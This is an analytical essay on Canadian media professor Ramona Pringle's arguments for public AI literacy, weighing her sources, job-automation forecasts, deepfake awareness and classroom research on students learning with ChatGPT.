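# Ramona Pringle on public AI literacy and AI in education

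## Who Ramona Pringle is and where she has stated her views

Ramona Pringle is a Canadian media producer and journalist whose work deals with how people live with technology. Toronto Metropolitan University (TMU), which was called Ryerson University until 2022, employs her as an associate professor. Her department, the RTA School of Media, is part of The Creative School, TMU's faculty for media, design and the cultural industries. Pringle was the founding director of the faculty's Innovation Studio, a group of incubators that give new projects space, equipment and advice. She became known as a technology columnist for CBC, Canada's public broadcaster.

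Pringle argues that ordinary people need to understand the digital technology around them, including AI, and that education has to change to prepare them. The issue became pressing for teachers in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes answers to typed requests. The release gave most people their first inkling of generative AI, according to a University of Alberta article that compares the technology with factory automation.

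### From interactive documentary to teaching

Pringle has a bachelor's degree in film and video from York University in Toronto and a master's in interactive media from New York University, where she also taught, according to her faculty profile at Toronto Metropolitan University. She acted in several films, including *Cinderella Man*, and hosted *The X*, a CBC pop culture show.

Pringle worked on two productions about technology before her work on AI. She was the interactive producer of *Digital Nation*, a project of *Frontline*, the documentary series of the American public broadcaster PBS. For it she developed "Your Stories", an online portal for material contributed by the public. She also wrote and directed *Avatar Secrets*, about her own journey into online games and the pull of the virtual world. FITC, which runs design and technology events, described it as a feature-length documentary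 for the iPad, told from a personal point of view. Neither project is about AI, but both look at technology from the user's perspective, as does most of her later work.

At the university she ran the Transmedia Zone, an incubator for new kinds of media and storytelling. According to *Ramona Pringle*, a biography from Interactive Ontario, on whose board she has served, the Innovation Studio then combined that zone with others for fashion and for design fabrication. She also directed the Global Campus Studio, where students work online with partner institutions abroad. In 2021 she won the university's President's Award for Excellence in Teaching.

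Future Makers is the part of her career closest to AI. It grew out of *Communities Create*, a programme she made in response to the COVID pandemic, and began in 2020 as a joint venture of The Creative School and the City of Toronto's Creative Technology Office. It runs workshops, panels and exhibitions for people who work in film, games, digital art and similar trades. The speakers' bureau NSB, on its page advertising her talks (*Ramona Pringle*), describes the purpose of Future Makers as exploring how AI fits into creative work.

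NSB also lists MediaSmarts, a Canadian digital literacy charity, among the boards on which Pringle has served. This is the only item in her biography that ties her to the teaching of digital literacy beyond her own students. MediaSmarts' *Board of Directors* for 2025–2026 does not include her, so she is no longer a member. The years of her term and what she did there are unclear, so her membership is evidence of an interest in digital literacy but not of support for any particular policy.

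Pringle has made interactive media, explained technology to a general audience and taught for well over a decade. Her biographies sometimes call her a researcher, but the work they list is productions, journalism and new courses, with no studies of how students learn. Her views on what education should do are therefore the judgement of an experienced teacher and producer, and evidence on whether a given way of teaching with AI improves learning has to come from other people.

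### Which posts she holds now

It's easy to get her current titles wrong, because organisations write a biography once and then leave it up for years.

Pringle can safely be described as an associate professor at Toronto Metropolitan University. In June 2025, her faculty profile listed her as an associate professor on leave. The university's expert directory still listed her as an associate professor in January 2026, and by August 2026 her profile no longer mentioned the leave. She has probably returned, though the university gave no dates or reason for the leave.

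Pringle no longer directs the Innovation Studio. The Creative School renamed it the Creative Enterprise Hub in September 2024, and Saifan (2024), in *The Creative School's newest hub helps students turn their creative passion*, quoted Robert Ott as the hub's director. Nine months later, Pringle's profile still listed her as director of the studio under its old name. "Founding director" is accurate regardless of who runs it now.

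It is less clear whether Pringle still directs the Transmedia Zone and the Global Campus Studio. The zone still existed inside the renamed hub in 2024, and Saifan mentions no separate head for it. Pringle's 2025 profile listed her as director of both, but the 2026 profile lists no directorships, which suggests, though only weakly, that she has given them up. The 2026 profile also says she is "currently producing" a web interview series called *Rdigitalife*, but the university carried that paragraph over unchanged from the older version.

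Pringle was a CBC columnist in 2018 and in 2020, but whether she still is in late 2026 is uncertain. ideacity's *Ramona Pringle*, written for a Toronto conference in June 2018, credits her with a national CBC column that ran on several platforms. Cool Tools' *249* (2020), the notes to a podcast episode of 22 October 2020, introduces her as a CBC tech columnist. NSB still called her a CBC columnist in June 2026, but it also still called her director of the Innovation Studio, almost two years after the renaming, so its description doesn't establish what she does today.

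Women in Film and Television gave Pringle its Digital Trailblazer Award in 2023 according to NSB, but in 2022 according to Elevate Festival's *Ramona Pringle*. This discrepancy is unimportant, but it is a fair sample of how reliable such pages are on details.

### Where she has spoken, and what each source can bear

Pringle's CBC columns should be a good source for her opinions, since the best source is usually a dated piece under the person's own name. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes the column as covering current affairs and the effects of technology and social media on people's lives, from work to relationships, which could easily include AI. But the organisations that credit her with the column point to no dated item on AI, and there is little dated material of any length on the subject in her own words. CBC's archive may well hold such columns,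 so it is worth checking before concluding that she had no position at a particular time.

Literary Review of Canada's *Ramona Pringle* page lists a signed article from earlier in her career, "Netflix Nation" (December 2015). A signed article is the right kind of source for her views, but this one is about whether television as people knew it will survive, not about AI literacy or AI in education.

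Her public appearances are of limited use because they came before ChatGPT. She spoke in a debate on digital technology at ideacity on 20 June 2018, and the Cool Tools podcast came out in October 2020. Recordings could show her general attitude to technology, and perhaps to AI as people then imagined it, but not what she thinks a teacher should do about a student who uses a chatbot. An event listing shows only that she was on the programme and what the topic was.

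University news is dated and quotes Pringle, but two of the items repeat the same statement. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Future Makers Week Toronto 2024* (2024), a press release of 1 October, quotes two sentences from her about giving creators "the tools, guidance, and community they need" in a changing world. Three weeks later, Sykora (2024) printed the same two sentences as separate quotations in *The Creative School’s Future Makers collaborates with City of Toronto*, where they are easy to mistake for a new statement. The statement refers to "emerging technologies" but doesn't mention AI.

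That week's programme included a workshop, led by Jason Theodor, on treating AI as a creative partner instead of a push-button tool, and a careers panel subtitled "AI from Interns to Execs". Pringle is not among the speakers named in the release for the evening of the panel. She co-founded Future Makers, so it seems fair to infer that she thinks creative workers should try AI out, but it would be a mistake to attribute Theodor's advice or the panellists' remarks to her.

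The NSB page, which advertises her talks, is the fullest account of what she offers to say about AI. Three of the five talks it lists involve AI. The descriptions are in the third person, so it is unclear whether she wrote or approved them. They are also undated, and some are probably old, since one cites "over 2 billion Facebook users", a number Facebook passed in 2017. They are good evidence of the themes she is willing to speak on but much weaker evidence of her exact wording, and they don't show how she would answer objections.

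Toronto Life's *How The Creative School is transforming education for an uncertain future* has the longest quotations from her on education. Her own faculty paid for the piece, which looks like a magazine feature but is labelled "Created for The Creative School". She may still mean what she says in it, as people often do in promotional material, but the piece exists to attract students, and nobody in it asks her a hard question.

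It needs careful reading in other ways too. It mentions AI twice, once as a topic for future workshops and once in a list of things people fear, where the writer is paraphrasing Pringle, not quoting her. It describes her as "at the helm" right after a sentence about The Creative School as a whole, but the posts it then names are directorships of two units within the school. It also says she founded Future Makers, whereas Sykora calls her a co-founder.

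The article's figures for the Innovation Studio deserve the same caution. Toronto Life gives 382 start-ups since 2019, while Saifan gives 422 companies and projects since 2013. If both were right and counted the same things, only about forty would date from the six years before 2019. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the two counts use different definitions or starting points. Both measure an incubator's output and have little bearing on whether Pringle is right about what everyone should learn.

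A writer can safely attribute direct quotations to Pringle, regardless of who paid for the page. Paraphrases and talk descriptions support only weaker claims, worded as "according to her school" or "according to her talk description". Remarks by other people at events she helped to organise represent only their own views.

### The terms of the debate

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in answer to a request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. McGill University's *Expert*, a notice offering journalists an academic to interview, borrowed CBC News's description of ChatGPT, in which a user types in a question or a task and the program, trained on billions of examples of text, produces a response designed to mimic a human. The central difficulty is that such a response can resemble what a knowledgeable person would write and still be false.

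Jon Dron, a computer scientist at Athabasca University who specialises in learning technologies, encountered this early on when he asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. According to Athabasca University's *ChatGPT doesn’t always get it right*, the first answers were fairly accurate, but later ones were not. Because he was asking about himself, Dron could notice the errors more easily than most people can when they ask about other topics.

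Three other terms, which people tend to confuse, describe the abilities and conduct of someone using such a tool. Digital literacy is the ability to use digital media, judge their content, and understand how they collect and use personal data. AI literacy is the ability to understand roughly how AI systems work, use them, judge their output, and decide when not to use them. Academic integrity is honesty in academic work, including disclosing whose work it is and what help the student used.

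Suppose a student writing an essay on public broadcasting is good at prompts, the typed requests that steer a chatbot. She asks for a first-year-level paragraph with one counterargument and one academic source, and the chatbot writes one. The source doesn't exist, but it has two authors, a believable title, a journal and a year, and she copies it into her bibliography.

She can clearly use the tool, which is part of AI literacy, but she doesn't know how it works. If she knew that a chatbot can produce a reference that only resembles the ones it learned from, she would have a reason to distrust this one. She might also have decided that a library database was a better place to look for sources.

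Ordinary digital literacy would also have helped her catch the mistake. Searching for the title in a library catalogue takes a minute and requires no knowledge of AI, only the habit of checking what a screen shows. Either kind of literacy would have been enough here, but the two don't always overlap. If she had pasted a friend's medical history into the chatbot to get a more vivid example, that would have been a failure of digital literacy, which includes knowing where personal data goes, however well she understood the model's tendency to invent things.

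Her honesty is a separate matter. If she told her teacher that she used ChatGPT, she has disclosed the help, though she is still citing an article she can't have read. A classmate might spot the invented source, replace it with a real one, read it, correct the paragraph, and hand in the essay as unaided work in a course that forbids AI. That classmate would know far more about AI but would have behaved worse. Lessons in how the software works would have helped the first student but wouldn't have addressed the classmate's dishonesty, and lessons in prompting wouldn't have helped with either problem.

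## Why she thinks everyone needs to understand AI

Pringle gives her reasons in two 2017 CBC columns, the descriptions of her talks, and some remarks in Toronto Life. Her combined argument is roughly that digital systems shape daily life and collect personal data, and that AI and robots will change work so much that nobody can say which jobs today's children will do. In her view, people therefore need someone to demystify AI for them, need traits such as curiosity and adaptability, and need to keep learning after they finish a degree.

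Her argument about daily life supports the conclusion fairly well. Her argument about jobs is weaker, partly because of its numbers and partly because it supports lifelong learning in general more than learning about AI in particular.

### Personal data

Pringle's CBC column of 2 May 2017 was titled *In the world of technology, it all keeps coming back to privacy*. Currier (2017), who teaches information science at the University of Pittsburgh, listed it under that title on a blog about ethics and technology. The title shows that Pringle's theme was privacy, but not what she wanted readers to do about it.

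A second column that year was about data as a commodity. *Regulating the Future Flows of Big Data Overseas*, a commentary in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, quotes Pringle as writing that data had overtaken oil as the world's most valuable resource. She also quoted Jonathan Taplin, a critic of the big technology companies, who called data "clearly the new oil". The column also discussed how difficult it is to regulate companies that are larger than many countries. According to Slaw, she pointed to a political solution in which the public interest should limit how companies use and sell data, and governments could run crucial parts of the data economy as public infrastructure.

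The comparison with oil is imperfect because using data doesn't use it up. A company can sell the same location history to an advertiser today and to an insurer next year, and the person it describes can't take it back. If anything, this strengthens Pringle's case, since it makes understanding the deal beforehand more valuable.

Canadians were already uneasy in February 2017, when a House of Commons committee heard that 92% of people in a recent poll were concerned about losing their privacy and 57% were very concerned. But people can worry about privacy without understanding how companies use their data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has described the online economy as so opaque that the average user finds it difficult to understand what companies do with personal information, or to consent to it meaningfully. That is good evidence for Pringle's premise but a problem for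 her remedy, because lessons can only do so much when companies' practices are hard to see.

The premise has become stronger since 2017. Matthew Johnson, director of education at MediaSmarts, told Nichol (2026) for *Decoding The Digital* that people now encounter AI every day in search results, chatbots, recommendations and scams. Even someone who never opens ChatGPT therefore has some reason to understand how such systems work.

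### The job forecasts

NSB says in its description of Pringle's talk on the future of learning that robotics and AI may displace "as much as 40%" of the workforce over the coming decades. The Ontario Professional Planners Institute put the figure at "almost half" in its *Keynote* (2019), the listing for a talk she gave that October. Neither organisation gives a source for its number.

Two well-known estimates are close to Pringle's numbers. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, at Oxford, calculated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. In *How the ‘robot revolution’ is changing jobs and businesses in Canada*, Marshall (2021) still described a 47% estimate as widely cited. The Brookfield Institute, a think tank at Pringle's university, put the figure for Canada at 42% over the next 10 to 20 years, and Charbonneau repeated it in an opinion column,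 *Re-humanizing work*. Pringle's numbers seem likely to come from these estimates, but this is a guess based on their size and timing.

If the guess is right, "at risk" became the stronger "displaced", and an estimate for the United States or Canada became a claim about "the human workforce". Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could technically do the work of an occupation. They didn't predict how many employers would buy the machines, or how many people would lose their jobs. Sean Mullin, who ran the Brookfield Institute, said in Huddle's *Weekend Thinking* (2016) that he did not expect all of the jobs at risk to disappear and that many would change instead. For example, an accounts clerk whose software now matches the invoices might spend the day chasing the ones that don't match. Her occupation is at high risk of automation, but she still has a job.

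The C.D. Howe Institute's *Don't Worry About the Robots, Canada* estimated that industries with a high concentration of vulnerable jobs accounted for only 1.7% of Canadian employment, or 310,000 jobs. Much of the gap between this figure and higher estimates like Brookfield's comes from counting industries instead of occupations. A hospital receptionist may have a very automatable job in an industry where most jobs are not, so she would count towards an estimate like Brookfield's but not towards the 1.7%.

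These figures are of little use in late 2026 because they all predate ChatGPT. The C.D. Howe Institute considered work that relies on creativity, critical thinking and social skills relatively safe, and gave nurses, lawyers and engineers as examples. AI systems now draft contracts and write a great deal of software, so the exposed jobs are partly different from those on the old lists, and there may well be more of them. Pringle's talk description has held up better, since it includes medicine, finance, journalism and even art among the fields that automation could reach. The 40% figure, however, should not be repeated as a forecast of job losses.

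The other number is an estimate that most children entering primary school will end up in kinds of job that don't yet exist. NSB's description of her talk for parents credits it to the World Economic Forum, and OPPI gave the share as 65%. The figure appears in the forum's 2016 report on the future of jobs, but the forum introduced it as "one popular estimate". The forum was repeating a number already in circulation, and its name has since made that number seem more authoritative than it should.

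The forecast is also hard to check. A child who started school in 2016 is about sixteen now, too young to have settled into a career. Even in 2040, the answer will depend on what counts as a new kind of job. A social media manager could count as one or as a publicist using new tools, and a broad enough definition would guarantee that the forecast comes true.

Pringle's argument would lose little without the two numbers. It depends only on the plausible claim that work will change a lot in ways that are hard to predict. But that claim doesn't directly support teaching AI literacy. If tools go out of date as quickly as her talk description suggests, a course built around this year's chatbot is a poor way to prepare a six-year-old for work. The claim better supports helping people get good at learning new things, and offering them teaching when they are forty.

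### Creativity, curiosity and the rest

That is more or less what Pringle recommends. The description of her talk for parents lists the skills as creativity, empathy, adaptability and resilience, with curiosity and a desire to learn perhaps the most important.

Creativity is the doubtful item, because the usual reason for including it is that machines don't have it. alis, the Alberta government's career-planning site, uses similar reasoning about collaboration, adaptability and conceptual thinking, which it says will "always" be an advantage for humans over machines, though that may not hold. Generative AI already produces stories, illustrations, songs and film clips that many clients will accept, and in her talk on learning, Pringle herself describes automation reaching into art and entertainment. It's odd to advise children to rely on creativity while warning that creative work is being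 automated too.

Toronto Metropolitan University's *Future Makers* page describes a 2024 workshop by Jason Theodor. The description, which is not in Pringle's words, defines creation as the manifestation of intent, which only a person has, and says AI can amplify that intent. This definition is defensible, but it offers illustrators less comfort than it seems to. A café owner who needs a poster is paying for the poster, so if software can make one she likes in a minute, she has little reason to hire an illustrator, even if his intentions are richer.

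Creativity could still matter in a different way, because somebody has to decide what is worth making, notice when a later version is worse than an earlier one, and answer for the result if it offends people. But this work takes fewer people than making everything by hand did, and beginners usually learned these skills by doing the work that software now does.

The case for curiosity and adaptability is stronger because their value doesn't depend on machines lacking them. A curious person is better off whether AI turns out to be good at everything or at very little. But these traits are vague as goals. Nobody opposes them, yet a school that adopted Pringle's list would still have to work out how to teach them and how to tell whether the teaching had worked.

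### What demystifying AI might do

In her talk for parents, Pringle sets out to demystify AI so that it can become part of children's "tool box – and toy box". She seems to assume that people who understand AI will be more at ease using it.

The evidence suggests the opposite. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel used cross-country data and six further studies to compare people's knowledge of AI with their willingness to use it. The people who knew least were typically the most willing. They were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to need human qualities, but they didn't think it was more capable or more ethical than other people did. The link between knowing less and being more willing was weaker for tasks that don't seem to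 need such qualities.

Tully and colleagues told marketers that demystifying AI might make it less attractive. For a teacher, that could be a good result, because a student who stops thinking of a chatbot as magic may use it less often but with better reason. Johnson made a similar point to Nichol, saying that even a basic grasp of how language models work makes people a lot more sceptical of what they produce. Still, comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less gives weaker evidence than a trial of an actual lesson, because the two groups probably differ in other ways too.

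This affects how to judge a programme built on Pringle's ideas, though it doesn't refute her. If AI literacy works, enthusiasm for AI may fall, so the number of people who have taken up the tools would be a bad measure of success.

The Diversity Institute, a research centre at Pringle's university, has a framework that is more specific than her talks about how much people need to know about AI. A few people need the deep skills to develop machine learning models, and a larger group needs to use tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot effectively (Toronto Metropolitan University, 2025). The most basic level is understanding what these tools are and recognising problems such as bias and threats to privacy. Wendy Cukier of the institute argued for AI literacy in every role, but accepted that most people don't need deep technical skills. That seems the most reasonable way to read Pringle's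 view that everyone needs to understand AI.

### What she has built on this view

Pringle's programmes are better evidence of her priorities than a talk description, because they required years of work and outside funding. Future Makers is the one that deals with AI directly. On its page, Pringle and three colleagues, including Anthea Foyer of the City of Toronto, write that "you can't shape policy without getting your hands dirty first". Although the statement is joint, it is one of the clearest expressions of her approach, which is that people should try a technology before they judge it.

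The 2024 programme followed that principle. In Theodor's workshop, writers used ChatGPT on their own projects, for brainstorming and for chores such as grant applications. A free exhibition of digital art dealt with the ethical and social effects of technology, including AI. Pringle moderated a session on the future of entertainment.

The Global Campus Studio teams students with partner institutions in places such as Dubai, Amsterdam and Seoul, and they have to cope with time zones and language barriers. According to Toronto Life, the school made it part of an official course because not every student has time for extracurricular projects. The studio teaches flexibility and isn't specifically about AI.

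Pringle told Toronto Life that education is "not something that you do in just four years", and The Creative School Pro puts her belief in lifelong learning into practice. It offers short online workshops for working professionals, recent graduates and people changing fields, with no degree required. She wants the school to forecast skills gaps five to ten years ahead. The first two programmes covered a game engine and production management for animation, and creative AI was among the subjects planned for later.

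These are sensible programmes, but they mostly serve people who work in media or hope to. A bus driver who wants to know why her phone keeps showing her the same kind of video would get little from them. So Pringle has built much more in response to the claim that work is changing than to the claim that everyone needs to understand AI.

### A deepfake, and what to teach about it

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they didn't. Suppose a retired teacher sees a video in which a familiar news anchor recommends an investment. The anchor looks and sounds right. A link underneath leads to a form, and a banner says the offer closes at midnight.

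A few years ago a lesson on deepfakes might have told him to look for strange hands, or lips that don't match the words. MediaSmarts now advises people not to rely on visual clues because, Johnson told Nichol, the fakes keep getting better and real footage sometimes has oddities that anyone who wants to doubt it can take for signs of fakery. So a man who trusts his eye could believe the false investment video and then dismiss a genuine clip of a politician because the lighting is peculiar.

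Johnson recommends looking at the context by asking where the video came from, whether a reliable news outlet or a professional fact-checker has confirmed or debunked it, and whether it is meant to provoke a strong feeling. In scams, the biggest warning sign is pressure to act at once, such as the midnight deadline here. The teacher could close the video, go to the broadcaster's own site, and find nothing there about an investment.

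He could also run a reverse image search on a still from the video. In Brock University's *Spotting fakes and facts* (2025), Mohammed Estaiteyeh, who works on digital teaching, recommends this along with fact-checking, and says that children can start on the basic concepts of AI literacy as early as Grade 4. The search may turn up the original if the scammers altered an old broadcast, but there is no original to find if they generated the whole scene, so an empty result doesn't show whether the video is real.

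Hardly any of this requires knowledge of AI. AI literacy adds the reason for the habit. Once he knows that software can produce a convincing face and voice cheaply, he has no excuse for treating either as proof. That can take ten minutes to teach, but the checking takes practice, so most of the lesson should be spent on it.

Being able to detect deepfakes or knowing how image generators work wouldn't help a student whose classmates make a fake sexual image of her. The image hurts her even if everyone who sees it knows it's fake. Johnson wants schools to confront the idea that a fake image does no harm, and to plan in advance how they will support victims.

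### Whose job is it?

Asking everyone to understand AI can take responsibility away from the companies that make it. If a company writes a privacy agreement that almost nobody can follow, teaching customers to read it treats them as the problem. The Privacy Commissioner's remarks about consent support this objection, as do those of Jennifer Good, a communication professor at Brock University, who says that people sit down in front of screens because they enjoy it and that understanding a screen doesn't remove its influence. Johnson, who teaches these skills for a living, agrees that too much of the responsibility falls on individual parents, teachers and users. The national literacy strategy he proposes would spread the burden of education more fairly, but it wouldn't by itself change what any company does.

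At a panel on automation run by DMZ, the start-up incubator at Pringle's university, a speaker named Krista argued that bureaucracies can't change fast enough, so individuals will have to take responsibility for the transition over the next 10 to 15 years. She may be right, but this is a bleak basis for policy, since the people with the least time and money to retrain are often the ones whose jobs are most at risk. Another panellist, Sean, pointed to the social safety net instead.

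A better reply is that regulation needs public support. Voters who don't know what companies collect are unlikely to demand limits on it, and no regulation will stop every scammer, since scammers are already breaking the law. On this view literacy and regulation support each other. Pringle's 2017 column, which calls for government action, fits this view well. Her talks fit it less well because they are mostly about how people can prepare themselves and their children for change, with little about what anyone else owes them. The objection therefore applies more strongly to her talks than to the column.

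The value of lessons may depend on whether a person can act on what they learn. The retired teacher can check a broadcaster's site, so lessons are a reasonable answer to his problem. They are a poor answer for a job applicant if software may have ranked her below other candidates because of her postal code. Even if she understands that this can happen, she can't do anything about it unless the employer has to tell her.

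Some educators think standard AI literacy concedes too much from the start. Critical AI literacy begins with who gains and who loses from AI, and it treats refusing the technology as a legitimate outcome. The Ontario Institute for Studies in Education's *Equity & Diversity in the Context of Critical AI Literacy* (2026), the announcement of an October panel, proposed moving educators "beyond critique toward refusal, resistance, agency, and action". One of the speakers, Leslie Chan of the University of Toronto Scarborough, studies how AI deepens inequalities by extracting data and concentrating power in a few platforms, and works on alternatives that communities would govern.

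Ordinary AI literacy also includes deciding when not to use a tool, but that is usually one person's decision about one task. Chan's kind of refusal is collective and concerns whether an institution should adopt a system at all. Pringle's material largely leaves this out. In her talk for parents, she places AI in the toy box, and Future Makers wants people to get hands-on experience before they shape policy. That order has some merit, since people who have used a system tend to criticise it more accurately. But a tenants' group doesn't need to use a landlord's screening software before objecting to it, and by the time everyone has tried a product, the institution may already have signed the contract.

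## Teaching students to use ChatGPT critically, or banning it

Pringle doesn't seem to have said anything in public about ChatGPT in class, cheating or school bans, though CBC's archive could hold an exception. The closest is a line in NSB's description of her talk for parents, which puts AI in children's "tool box". A parent could agree with that and still want a nine-year-old to write a book report without AI. The line suggests only that she would oppose keeping AI out of childhood altogether.

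Pringle's views on teaching methods bear indirectly on this question. The description of her talk on learning calls the mass lecture overdue for change and favours experiential education. According to Toronto Life, up to 100 students in one of her school's courses work together on problems with industry partners. A teacher who watches a team work for weeks learns more about who did what than one who receives a finished essay. But Pringle recommends this kind of course as preparation for a changing world, not as an answer to chatbots. Other people, several of them at her own university, are the ones debating the use of ChatGPT in class.

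### The case for teaching with it

Supporters of teaching with AI usually start from the fact that students already use it. In a 2025 KPMG survey, 73% of Canadian students said they used AI for schoolwork, and 45% said it was their first instinct when they got an assignment (cited in Sidhu, *It's hard to be a prof in the age of AI*, a feature in TMU's student newspaper). American teachers told Gecker (2025) that assigning written work outside class was now like asking students to cheat.

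These figures show that a ban on AI in take-home work is hard to enforce, but not that using AI is good for anyone. The 73% includes students who ask for practice questions as well as those who hand in generated text, and 36% said they regularly had AI generate essays and reports. Nearly half of the students surveyed thought their critical thinking had got worse. They may be wrong, since people are poor judges of their own learning, but if they're right, they need lessons in when not to use AI.

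A second argument is that students will encounter AI at work. *TMU professors explore AI's evolving role in education* (Grady, 2024) describes professors who have students engage critically with AI tools for this reason, including law professor Jake Okechukwu Effoduh. Robert Dowler, who teaches urban planning at TMU, changed his syllabus in early 2023 for the first time in six years. He told Holyk in *TMU Grapples With ChatGPT in the Classroom* that students could use ChatGPT for a literature review or first draft if they thoroughly checked and edited the result. He said he now gave more marks for evaluation and analysis.

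Dowler's course was for fourth-year students, who had spent three years learning what a sound planning argument looks like, so they had some chance of noticing a bad one. First-year students don't have that knowledge yet and could miss the chance to acquire it if software writes their drafts. AJ Cordeiro, a colleague of Pringle's in the RTA School of Media, told Sidhu that universities are moving from certifying that someone can make a thing to certifying that they "can be held responsible for it". That seems right about many jobs, but people can hardly answer for a script or a budget that they couldn't have judged without help. The argument from work therefore supports teaching AI use late in a programme much more strongly than teaching it early.

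The third argument is that students learn a chatbot's faults by examining its answers. Students in a TMU course on pollution and waste management asked a chatbot complex questions and checked its answers against peer-reviewed studies. Émilie Quenneville, a public health student, told Sidhu that the answers were inaccurate and their wording was biased. She was already sceptical, though, so the exercise mostly confirmed her view, and the lesson is most needed by students who would have believed the answers.

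Lessons about particular faults also go out of date. In March 2023 Allyson Miller, an academic integrity specialist at TMU, explained that ChatGPT couldn't reason and didn't know what day it was. *In a world of AI generated content* (Grady, 2023) describes a test on 28 February in which it gave a date in October 2020. Chatbots now give the right date and work through long mathematical proofs. A student who learned in 2023 to look for silly mistakes would be badly prepared to catch one wrong figure in a fluent answer. As with deepfakes, the habit worth teaching is checking an independent source.

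None of this requires students to use AI themselves. A teacher can print a chatbot's answer about Plato and ask the class to find the invented reference. Even a school that bans students from using generative AI can run that lesson and teach how companies train the models and what happens to the data people type in.

### Honest use and learning

Arguments about cheating often confuse whether a student was honest with whether the student learned anything. A Toronto Life feature on ChatGPT at university described a student named Abhinash, who had the bot write abstracts for his scientific papers and finish work when he was stuck. He rewrote the ideas he liked and never tried to pass off its text as his own. Whether he cheated depends on what his instructors allowed and what he told them, but even full disclosure wouldn't have given him practice at writing abstracts.

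If a student secretly has a chatbot quiz her every night in a course that forbids all use of AI, she may well learn more than her classmates, but she is still breaking the rule. Toronto Metropolitan University's *How to study with AI* (2026) warns students that even a study aid can breach academic integrity rules if the course doesn't allow it.

Sean Kheraj, TMU's vice-provost academic, said in a July 2026 interview with Toronto Metropolitan University Magazine that the university wants transparency about AI and that an instructor can't grade work a student has outsourced. Transparency doesn't solve the grading problem, because a student who admits that ChatGPT wrote the whole essay still hasn't submitted any of their own work to grade.

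### What experiments have found about learning

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of whether students learn when they use AI, published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in three groups. One group had only their usual books and notes. The second had a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version of GPT-4, which was instructed to give hints instead of answers and was given teachers' material about each problem. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

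During practice, the plain chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%, compared with books and notes. In the exam, which students took without AI, those who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI, so the hints removed the harm, but the higher practice scores led to no clear gain in the exam. The students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask students whether AI helps them.

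A World Bank trial in Nigeria had a better result. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025), reports that first-year senior secondary students were randomly offered six weeks of teacher-supervised after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations more than those of students without the programme, enough to move an average student to about the 59th percentile. The gain was 0.31 standard deviations on a broader test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI.

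Bhatnagar, in *Is AI becoming TMU students' best teacher?*, repeated the World Bank's more striking version of the result, that the gains equalled a year and a half to two years of ordinary schooling. That figure is large partly because students in comparable school systems tend to gain little on such tests in a normal year. The comparison students got no extra sessions, so some of the benefit may have come from additional hours of English with a teacher present. The trial is good evidence that a supervised programme with a chatbot can work, but weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the gains.

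The two results are compatible, since tutoring students under supervision and doing their homework for them are very different uses of the same model. A Stanford review of November 2026 found a similar pattern across more studies. *Education Week* reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* that only 52 of the 1,686 papers the reviewers considered could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

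Both trials used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. A newer model would make fewer mistakes and probably explain things better, but students could still copy its answers without thinking, so the harm that Bastani and colleagues found could easily persist. The trials measured what happened when students practised with a chatbot, but didn't test whether lessons in checking its output made them better at checking, which is a bigger gap for anyone deciding whether to teach critical use.

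### One essay under four rules

An MIT committee (2026) offers instructors sample course policies that range from unrestricted AI use to strict prohibition, including one that requires AI. Such policies set out what students may do, but a teacher also has to know what the finished work shows about the student.

In the earlier example of the essay on public broadcasting, first-year students might have to write 1,500 words on whether Canadians should keep paying for CBC.

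If a teacher bans AI for a take-home essay, the work of a student who obeys is evidence of nearly everything the teacher cares about, from research to sentence structure, but the teacher can't tell who obeyed. Aaron Romoslawski, an assistant principal in Michigan, told Klein (2023), in *ChatGPT Cheating*, that the signs of AI use were almost always obvious because a student's work suddenly got much better. But he could only count the cases he noticed. A student who used ChatGPT from the first week, or who asked it to imitate a mediocre student's writing, would show no sudden improvement.

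Software can't settle whether a student used ChatGPT either. Sidhu cites a 2023 Stanford study in which popular detectors flagged about 61% of essays by non-native English writers as machine-made. Detectors may have improved since, but even one that wrongly flagged only 1% of honest essays would flag four students in a course with 400 honest students. Instructors' suspicions can be wrong too. Sidhu mentions a fourth-year TMU student who spent months fighting an allegation after her instructor found her vocabulary suspiciously advanced.

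A teacher can instead allow AI and ask students to disclose how they used it and what it contributed, as Cordeiro does for some assignments. The teacher can then judge whether the argument about CBC holds together, whether the sources are real, and how sensibly the student describes her choices. He can't judge whether she could have written a decent paragraph alone. He also depends on her honesty, because she could admit to "brainstorming" with AI without mentioning that it then wrote three pages. A document's version history helps, though a student could retype a chatbot's text. Asking her about the essay for ten minutes would probably tell him more.

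Under another rule, the teacher gives the whole class the same chatbot draft and asks for a critique. The draft gets a date wrong, cites an article that doesn't exist, and assumes that private broadcasters would serve remote towns if CBC closed. Questioning that assumption deserves more marks than catching the wrong date, because understanding an argument is harder than checking a fact. This rule is the best of the four for judging critical use, but it shows little about whether students can build an argument themselves. It's also easy to cheat on at home, since another chatbot will criticise the draft in seconds.

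Writing in class without devices gives the teacher the best evidence of what each student can do alone. Jason Boyd, who teaches English at TMU, told Sidhu that he now puts more emphasis on in-class work. But an hour in class leaves no time for serious research or for rewriting a weak draft, and it favours people who write quickly. In 2023, Miller suggested making time for written work in class by having students watch lectures at home. This would also mean fewer of the mass lectures that Pringle criticises in her talk.

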